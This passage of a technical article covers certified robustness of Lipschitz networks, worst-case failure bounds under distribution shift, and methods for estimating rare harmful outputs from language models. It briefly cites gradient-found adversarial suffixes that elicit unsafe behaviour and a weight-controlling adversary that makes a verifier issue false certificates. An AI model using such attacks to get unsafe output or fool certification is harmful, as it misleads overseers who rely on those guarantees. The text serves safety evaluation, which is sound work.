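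This method doesn't work directly on convolutional filters. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore has no learned filters. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, an equal number in each of four directions, and combines channels with orthogonal matrices.

#### Which methods enforce the constraint

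| Method | Is the constant at most 1, apart from rounding? |
|---|---|
| Penalty towards orthogonal weights | Not guaranteed |
| Division by an estimated spectral norm | Only if the estimate is not too low |
| Cayley, AOL, BRO, SLL | Yes |
| CPL | Yes, if the spectral norm is exact or too high |
| SOC, LOT | Up to the error of the series or of Newton's method |
| LipNeXt | Yes after each reset, approximately in between |

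The problem in the second row is common because developers usually estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ. Brau and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and every certified distance too large. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above.

Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that a network computed in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function. Murray found counterexamples to certificates issued by a formally verified program that assumes exact arithmetic. An adversary who controls the weights can make that program issue false certificates for ordinary test images. To fix this, Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant from exact arithmetic and separately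 bounds how far rounding can move the outputs.

### Training for margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have certified distances close to zero if its margins are small. The certified distance is M/(√2·L), where the margin M is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. With L = 1, a certified distance of r requires a margin of √2·r, which is about 0.2 for r = 36/255, the most common radius in published tests.

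Brau and colleagues give the usual training loss, which is cross-entropy with an offset m and a temperature t. It subtracts m from the correct class's score, divides all scores by t, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. For two classes it is

t × log(1 + exp((m − M)/t))

The offset sets the target margin, typically √2·L·r. As t falls to zero, the loss approaches max(0, m − M), which is zero for every example that has reached the target. The temperature therefore determines which examples influence training. Suppose m = 0.2 and two examples have margins of 0.1 and 0.4. The slope of the loss, which measures how strongly training increases each margin, is 0.73 for the first and 0.12 for the second at t = 0.1. At t = 1, the slopes are 0.52 and 0.45, so training keeps enlarging margins that have already met the target. This agrees with Brau and colleagues' observation that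 higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy.

Enlarging the margin on one example can also limit the margin on another. If a classifier correctly gives two images different labels, their certified distances add up to at most the distance between them, because no image can receive both labels. Lai and colleagues argue more generally that a 1-Lipschitz network has limited capacity and cannot enlarge its margins indefinitely, especially on large datasets. Their logit annealing loss gives less weight to examples with ample margins. It multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class after the offset, and β is a positive number. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss and 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy.

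### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified robust accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change smaller than r alters the answer. In these tests, the size of a change is the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of size 36/255 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 0.65 of a step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

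The table shows leading results as percentages. BRONet is the network of Lai and colleagues, trained with logit annealing. "Extra images" are training images generated by a diffusion model.

| Model | Parameters | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | | |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
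| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| *ImageNet* | | | | | |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported |

Hu and colleagues also trained a two-billion-parameter model for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It reached 41.0 per cent clean accuracy and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 18.8 per cent and 14.2 per cent for an earlier model with 51 million parameters.

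Making a network larger helps clean accuracy more than certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, making LipNeXt four times larger raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius by 2.6 points, because the larger network overfitted the small training set. Extra images help with overfitting, but Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added only about 5 per cent of certified accuracy. On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of an 86-million-parameter BRONet that trained on two million extra images.

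How far constrained networks fall behind unconstrained ones depends on the task. An ordinary ResNet-56 with under a million parameters classifies about 93 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The largest LipNeXt nearly matches this, but has about 600 times as many parameters. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters reaches about 76 per cent, 19 points above the best LipNeXt. The best unconstrained models do much better than either ResNet.

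### A published result in the margin bound

If inputs keep their correct labels as they move, the margin bound for a classifier becomes

error under Q ≤ 1 − (certified accuracy at r) + ε/r

For the largest LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, whose clean error is 0.073, this gives the following bounds.

| Radius r | Share not certified | Bound, ε = 0.001 | Bound, ε = 0.01 | Bound, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
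| 36/255 | 0.183 | 0.190 | 0.254 | 0.891 |
| 72/255 | 0.314 | 0.318 | 0.349 | 0.668 |
| 108/255 | 0.442 | 0.444 | 0.466 | 0.678 |

At ε = 0.01, the model is guaranteed to classify at least 74.6 per cent of images correctly under any distribution in the W1 ball, ignoring a small sampling error in the test. The ramp version would give an error bound of about 0.20 if certified accuracy falls linearly between radius 0 and 36/255. LipNeXt's error bound on ImageNet at the same ε is 0.588 + 0.071 = 0.659.

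These bounds give some information about average accuracy but are not useful for rare failures. Even at ε = 0, the first column of the margin bound is 18 per cent, while a tolerance of one failure in a thousand would need a certified accuracy above 99.9 per cent.

The transport radii are also small compared with ordinary changes in photographs. Raising every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 brightens it slightly and moves it a distance of 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.8. If this happens to all images, the W1 distance is also about 2.8 (ignoring values already near the maximum), because the mean image moves that far. The bound is then vacuous at every radius in the table. A transport radius of ε = 0.01 allows this change in only about one image in 280. A metric suited to brightness, like those of Kumar and colleagues, would make the shift small, but these networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1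 only for Euclidean distance between pixel values.

### Attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention layers. The input to an attention layer is a sequence of vectors called tokens. For each token, the layer takes its dot product with every token in the sequence, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. Learned matrices transform the tokens before each of these operations, but the problem can be seen without them.

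Suppose the tokens are the three numbers 0, c and −c. The first token's scores are all zero, so its three weights are equal and its output is 0. If this token moves to a small value h, its scores against the other two become hc and −hc. The weight on c rises and the weight on −c falls, so the output moves by about h(2c² + 1)/3. This is h for c = 1, 67h for c = 10 and 6,667h for c = 100. The rate grows without limit as c increases, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Limiting the size of the tokens makes the constant finite, but it can still grow with the square of that limit.

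One replacement scores a pair of tokens by the negative of their squared distance. In the example with c = 10, the first token gives almost no weight to the distant tokens, and its output moves by about h. Brau and colleagues report that the distance-based layer is Lipschitz, but that its bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. Another method rescales the attention scores during training.

LipsFormer (2023) replaces every component of a vision transformer with a Lipschitz one. It computes attention scores with a scaled cosine similarity and weights its residual connections. In place of layer normalization, it only subtracts the mean of each token's entries. Layer normalization also divides by their standard deviation, so it amplifies changes without limit when the entries are nearly equal.

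Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider these designs better suited to stabilizing training. LipNeXt uses shifts instead of attention to combine information from neighbouring positions, and adapts the overall layout of LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network with convolutional layers. Chu extends the adversarial score to attention and layer normalization, which avoids the need for a global constant but does not enlarge the margins.

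### Adding noise to the input

Gaussian noise can smooth any system, including one with attention, without access to its weights. Suppose that the developer adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input before the system processes it. Let g(x) be the probability that the system fails on x after this noise. Then g has a Lipschitz constant of at most

1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ

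even though the failure indicator itself jumps. Let Ψ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which gives the probability of a value below a given number. Brau and colleagues cite a lemma that Ψ⁻¹(g(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ for any failure set. Applying Ψ recovers g(x), and the slope of Ψ is never more than 1/√(2π), so multiplying the two constants gives the result. If the failures fill everything on one side of a flat boundary, g reaches this slope at the boundary, so no smaller constant works for every failure set.

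The Lipschitz bound now applies directly to a failure probability:

(noisy failure probability under Q) ≤ (noisy failure probability under P) + 0.4ε/σ

In the earlier two-point example, suppose the distance to failure is 0.01, the boundary is flat and σ = 0.25. The shift then raises the failure probability from 0.484 to 0.5, compared with a jump from 0 to 1 without noise. The shift has little effect because the noise already causes frequent failures under P, where testers can count them.

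The guarantee is no better than the system's performance on noisy inputs. With σ = 0.25, noise moves a typical CIFAR-10 image by about 14, far more than any certified radius above. For ε = 0.01, drift adds 0.016 to the noisy error rate, so a classifier that misclassifies 20 per cent of noisy images would have a bound of 0.216, below LipNeXt's 0.254. Larger noise reduces the drift term but makes the images harder to recognize.

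Testing this guarantee is cheap, since one noisy run per test input is enough to estimate the average failure probability. But the deployed system then gives random answers. Randomized smoothing removes most of this randomness by running the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returning the most common answer. If the two most common classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under the noise, the answer cannot change within a distance of

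(σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

For randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25 and top-two class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.32. The majority vote jumps between answers, so its failure indicator has no finite Lipschitz constant. A guarantee therefore has to use these radii in the margin bound.

Certifying one image this way takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, according to Hu and colleagues, so most evaluations use at most 1,000 test images. They also say that existing methods wrongly certify up to 0.1 per cent of inputs, which they consider too many for security-critical uses. In the margin bound, such errors add at most about 0.001, which is small compared with an uncertified share of 18 per cent but large for a system that may fail only once in a million uses. The smoothing also requires continuous inputs, such as pixels or sensor readings, so it does not apply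 directly to text.

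## Rare failures and language models: how small the bound can get

The best error bound for the largest LipNeXt was 0.19, while a regulator who tolerates one failure in a million trips needs a bound of 0.000001. Better networks and larger test sets can close only part of this gap, because the ramp and margin bounds are upper bounds on the worst-case failure probability over the W1 ball, and that probability itself has a positive lower bound.

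### A floor that does not depend on the failure rate

Suppose an adversary picks a share q of the inputs at random, without checking which are closest to failure, and moves each one to its nearest failure. The average distance moved is q × E_P[d(x, A)], so a budget of ε is enough for q = ε/E_P[d(x, A)], or for every input if this ratio exceeds 1. All the moved inputs fail, and therefore

worst-case failure probability ≥ min(1, ε / E_P[d(x, A)])

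The failure probability under P does not appear on the right-hand side. Two systems with the same mean distance to failure therefore have the same floor, even if one fails on one in a thousand test inputs and the other never fails under P.

In the running example, the mean distance is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.846, so the floor at ε = 0.01 is 0.0054. Chu's lower bound, which gives every input the same budget, was 0.0073, and the exact worst case was 0.028. The floor alone requires ε ≤ 0.0000018 to keep the worst case at one in a million. The exact formula is stricter because an adversary would move the inputs at distance 0.1 first. Moving a millionth of the mass by 0.1 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.0000001, so ε can be at most 0.0000001. At this radius, one input in ten million may move by one unit, or one in 200 million by 20 units.

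A better proof cannot remove the floor, because the W1 ball contains the distribution that produces an ordinary input from P with probability 1 − q and an input that causes a catastrophe with probability q. If q is one in a million, only about one in a thousand tests of a thousand inputs would include a catastrophic input, so testers would rarely notice the shift.

A better system can lower the floor only by increasing the mean distance to failure, and in a bounded input space that distance has a limit. Two CIFAR-10 images can be at most √3072 ≈ 55.4 apart. If a classifier can give more than one answer, no correctly classified image is further than that from an error, so the floor is at least ε/55.4 for every such classifier. Keeping the worst-case failure rate to one in a million therefore requires ε ≤ 0.000055. The slight brightening described earlier, 0.05 on every colour value, moves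 an image by 2.8, so a shift within this radius can brighten at most one image in 50,000 this way.

The effect is well known for financial and environmental risks, where failure means that some quantity exceeds a high threshold x. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) covers quantities whose probability of exceeding x falls like a power of x. It proves that over a W1 ball with the usual distance, the worst-case probability behaves like ε/x for large x whenever the reference probability falls faster than 1/x. For example, if the reference probability is 1/x³ for x above 1 and ε = 0.01, then at x = 100 the reference probability is 0.000001 and the worst-case probability is about 0.00014.

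| Threshold x | Probability under P | Worst case in the W1 ball |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000001 | 0.000011 |

At the higher threshold, the worst case is about 11,000 times the reference value. Birghila and colleagues explain that even a very small Wasserstein ball contains distributions whose tails fall at very different rates.

### Why samples cannot establish such a small radius

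Methods that compare samples cannot, in practice, establish a radius as small as 0.0000001. The distance between N samples and their source distribution shrinks only as N^(−1/d) in d dimensions (for d above 2), so a million samples in ten dimensions leave a distance of about 0.25, ignoring constants. Reaching 0.0000001 would take about 10⁷⁰ samples.

Kuhn and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that this rate is essentially optimal, and a simple geometric argument shows why. Suppose the source is uniform on a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the sample has a million points. A transport plan from the source to the sample moves every point of the cube to some sample point, so each point travels at least the distance to its nearest sample point. A ball of radius r in ten dimensions has volume 2.55r¹⁰, so a million balls of radius 0.2 cover at most 26 per cent of the cube, and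 at least 74 per cent lies further than 0.2 from every sample point. Repeating the calculation for all radii shows that the average distance to the nearest sample point is at least 0.2, wherever the sample points are.

Testers who only want to cover sampling error don't need a Wasserstein radius. If 3 million inputs drawn independently from P produce no failures, the binomial test shows with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability under P is at most one in a million, regardless of dimension.

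For drift, the slow rate is a more serious obstacle. Testers with inputs from both P and Q cannot tell a tiny drift from none by measuring W1(P, Q) directly, because even two batches of a million points from the same ten-dimensional source would appear to be about 0.2 apart. The survey describes a way around this for linear models, which depend on each input only through a one-dimensional projection, where the error shrinks like 1/√N. A tester with a fixed score can do the same by comparing the distributions of the score, but a radius of 0.0000001 would still take about 10¹⁴ samples, and with that many inputs from Q it would be easier to count the failures.

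### Distances between texts

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A natural distance between two texts is the smallest number of token edits (insertions, deletions and replacements) needed to turn one into the other. A failure indicator changes by at most 1 between any two texts, and different texts are at least one edit apart, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The constant is exactly 1 unless all texts fail or none do, because some single edit must turn a safe text into a failing one.

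The Lipschitz bound is then finite:

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + ε

where ε is the average number of edits per prompt under the cheapest coupling. Unfortunately, ordinary drift involves many edits. If every user starts adding the word "please", and it is a single token, ε is 1 and the bound is vacuous. If one prompt in a hundred arrives with a 2,000-token document attached, ε is 20. In that example, 99 per cent of the prompts are unchanged, so the failure probability can rise by at most 0.01, which is the total variation distance between the old and new prompts. Counting edits gives a bound 2,000 times worse, because the count charges for the length of the document and the indicator can still rise only by 1.

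The exact formula is better than the Lipschitz bound here too, since it uses the number of edits between each prompt and the nearest failing one. If that number is at least k for every prompt that P produces, the worst case is at most ε/k. But attackers have found short strings that work on many prompts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) cites research that uses gradients to find adversarial suffixes, tokens added to the end of a prompt to elicit unsafe behaviour. If a single ten-token suffix makes a model fail on any prompt, every prompt is at most ten edits from failure, and the worst case is at least ε/10. Keeping the worst case to one in a million would then limit the shift to an average of at most one edited token per 100,000 prompts.

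Another option is to measure distance between embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes for texts. Texts with similar meanings usually have nearby embeddings. Rewording a question may take a dozen edits but hardly move its embedding, so harmless drift no longer requires a large radius.

However, the indicator's Lipschitz constant L is no longer fixed at 1. It is now at least the reciprocal of the distance between the closest pair of safe and failing texts. If two such texts have embeddings 0.02 apart, L is at least 50, and a drift of 0.1 gives a bound above 5. If two texts share an embedding and only one causes a failure, no finite constant exists. Both problems are plausible because an embedding model learns which texts are similar in topic, and a small change of wording can turn a harmless request into a harmful one on the same topic. The high dimension of embeddings also makes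 the sampling problem worse. In 1,000 dimensions, the factor N^(−1/d) is 0.986 for a million samples, only 1.4% smaller than for one sample.

A developer could instead use the language model's own input embeddings. The model is a continuous function of these embeddings, but its attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Random sampling as a source of smoothness

A language model usually chooses its output at random. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, and then draws the next token with probabilities

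p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j/T))

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. For fixed weights, the probability of a bad output is therefore a continuous function of the logits, even though each individual output is either bad or not. This randomness smooths the failure indicator much as Gaussian noise on the input did, without making the input harder to read.

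The amount of smoothing depends on the temperature T. When the logit of one token rises, its probability rises at the rate p(1 − p)/T, which is at most 1/(4T). The maximum slope is 0.25 at T = 1 and 2.5 at T = 0.1. In the limit as T falls to zero, the model always outputs the token with the largest logit, so the probability becomes a step function of the logit. The temperature corresponds to 1/k in the earlier example of increasingly steep sigmoids.

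#### Small changes in the logits

Suppose that a change in the prompt moves every logit by at most δ, and that T = 1. The numerator of p_i grows by a factor of at most e^δ. Every term in the denominator shrinks by a factor of at most e^δ, so the whole sum does too. The probability of the token therefore grows by a factor of at most

e^δ × e^δ = e^(2δ)

At other temperatures the factor is e^(2δ/T). The same reasoning also bounds the odds p/(1 − p), whose denominator is a sum over the other tokens only. This bound is slightly tighter and never exceeds 1 when we convert it back to a probability. The next table gives the highest probability that a token starting at one in a million can reach.

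| Largest change in any logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000015 |
| 1 | 0.0000074 | 0.000055 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.55 | nearly 1 |

For small changes, this is a much better guarantee than the Lipschitz bound because it multiplies the starting probability instead of adding the same amount to every probability, so a rare output stays rare. If the logits change by at most L per unit of distance and no prompt moves further than β, the average probability of a bad token at T = 1 grows by a factor of at most e^(2Lβ).

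#### Long moves

The factor grows exponentially with distance, so the bound gives little protection once a prompt moves far enough. Let L = 1 and T = 1, and suppose that the bad token has probability one in a million on every prompt under P. Moving a prompt by one unit can raise this to 0.0000074. Moving it by 8.3 units can raise it to 0.94, if the logits can keep changing at the maximum rate over that distance. An adversary with a W1 budget therefore does the most damage by moving a few prompts far. With ε = 0.01, it can move a share 0.01/8.3 = 0.0012 of the prompts by 8.3 units, which raises the average probability to about 0.0011, or 1,100 times its starting value.

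Lowering the bad token's probability under P from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the worst case by less than a third, to about 0.0008. The adversary's best move is then 11.9 units long. The reduction is small because the distance an adversary needs grows only logarithmically as the starting probability falls.

#### Many tokens

Most harmful outputs are longer than one token. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of a completion as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If every logit changes by at most δ at every step, each of the n token probabilities grows by a factor of at most e^(2δ), and their product by a factor of at most e^(2δn). The probability of a set of bad outputs is a sum of such products, so the same bound applies.

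For δ = 0.01, the factor is 7.4 for 100 tokens and about 485 million for 1,000 tokens. Keeping it below 10 for a 1,000-token answer requires δ below about 0.0012. The limit on δ must also hold after every possible beginning of the answer, including those the model almost never produces, since they may lead to the rare failure.

The compounded factor is pessimistic because it assumes that every step pushes in the harmful direction by the full amount, while in practice many of the changes cancel. Accumulation is still a problem, though. Yang and colleagues face it in a different setting, where their method compares the probability of an output under two versions of a model. They point out that modest differences at single steps can multiply over a long output and make the ratio of the two probabilities very unstable.

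### Estimating how often rare outputs occur

The bounds for sampled outputs start from the failure probability under P, which random testing cannot measure when it is tiny. Even a tiny probability matters at scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

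Let g(x) be the probability of a bad output on prompt x. The failure probability under P is the average of g(x) over prompts drawn from P. Some recent methods for studying it vary the prompt and treat the output as determined by the prompt, while others fix one prompt and vary the output.

#### Varying the prompt

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* estimates the probability that a given target token has the largest logit on a random input. This is P(A), where A is the set of such inputs, and in the experiments it lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The paper describes opposite faults in two earlier kinds of method. Searches over input texts often find no input that triggers a very rare token, and so estimate its probability as zero. A second method splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns n inputs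 into n² artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

The paper's own method, GA-AMLS, breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the population passes each threshold and it takes nine rounds to reach the target, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. The copies come from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so an inaccurate fit biases the result.

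In experiments that weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat the recombination method on one-layer and four-layer transformers and nearly tied with it on two-layer ones. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. The second comparison is the relevant one for a safety bound, because overestimating P(A) weakens the guarantee, while underestimating it makes the guarantee false. But a method that usually overestimates still doesn't provide a proven upper limit.

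#### Varying the output

Liu and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and generate many answers in parallel. At intervals, they pause and use the model's internal representations to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful. They then continue about the same number of answers from each group, weighting each answer so that the group's total probability stays unchanged. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look dangerous and together have weight 0.01. If there are four groups, the dangerous one gets 250 continuations, each with weight 0.01/250 = 0.00004. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

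A poor grouping affects the estimate's spread but does not bias it. A single run can still give an estimate that is far too low, for instance if no harmful answer appears. Liu and colleagues also prove that the estimate is approximately normal when the number of parallel answers is large, so testers could compute an approximate upper confidence limit.

A different approach is to make the failure common and then correct for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, this can estimate harmful-output probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, where ordinary sampling would produce 0.05 harmful answers on average.

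Yang and colleagues change the model's weights instead and reach much rarer events, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. They tested their method on more than 300 events with independently estimated reference probabilities, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion). For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used for training. On GPT-2 it used 128 samples per estimate after training, and for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ the average 95th-percentile error was 1.2 orders of magnitude. A guarantee at this confidence level would therefore have to allow for estimates about 16 times too low.

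Methods that alter a model to make failures common can miss some of the ways in which the original model fails, which can weaken guarantees based on them. If a failure occurs in two equally likely ways and the altered model almost never produces one of them, the estimate will typically be half the true value, even though the samples look consistent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they observe cannot rule out paths to the event that their samples miss.

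#### Where the estimates fit in the bound

A method that varies the prompt can estimate the failure probability under P directly, at least when the failure is a single token. If a method holds the prompt fixed, it estimates g(x) for only that prompt, and testers then have to average over many prompts drawn from P. That average can depend on prompts too rare to appear in the sample. If one prompt in a million always produces a harmful answer and the others never do, the failure probability is one in a million, but a sample of a thousand prompts would probably not include the harmful one.

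None of these methods supplies the term for drift. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* comes closest, since its estimates can show how sensitive a model is to changes in the input. Measuring g(x) before and after a set of edits would show how steeply the failure probability rises under those edits. Like the average gradient at the test inputs, these measurements don't bound the effect of changes that testers didn't try.

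More accurate estimates of rare failures also have little effect on the worst-case failure probability within a W1 ball. If the failure probability under P in the running example were 10⁻⁹ instead of zero, the worst case at ε = 0.01 would still be 0.028.

### Restrictions that lower the floor

The bound has a floor because a small share of the probability mass can move a long way, so each way of lowering the floor either limits such moves or makes them add more to the Wasserstein distance.

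- **A cap on every move.** If no input can move further than β, the floor disappears, and in the running example nothing fails for any β below 0.1.
- **A higher-order distance.** With W2, which makes rare long moves more expensive, a worst case of one in a million in the running example allows a radius of 0.0001, a thousand times the W1 value.
- **A limit on likelihood ratios.** If no input is more than R times as likely under Q as under P, then Q(A) ≤ R × P(A), and a failure that is rare in testing stays rare.

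Estimates of rare-output probabilities are valuable when likelihood ratios are limited, because the bound is proportional to P(A). For R = 100, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ under P guarantees a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁷ under Q. The drawback is that the limit rules out any Q with inputs that P never produces, such as prompts in a format that did not exist at the time of testing.

A limit on an f-divergence, which is the average of some function of the likelihood ratio, is weaker. Birghila and colleagues prove that the worst case under the most common f-divergences depends on the reference probability, but to varying degrees. For a chi-squared divergence of at most 0.01, their formula gives a worst case of about 0.0001 when the reference probability is one in a million, and 0.00001 when it is one in a hundred million. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the same limit, the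 two worst cases are about 0.0016 and 0.001, so making the failure a hundred times rarer under P lowers the worst case by only about 40 per cent.
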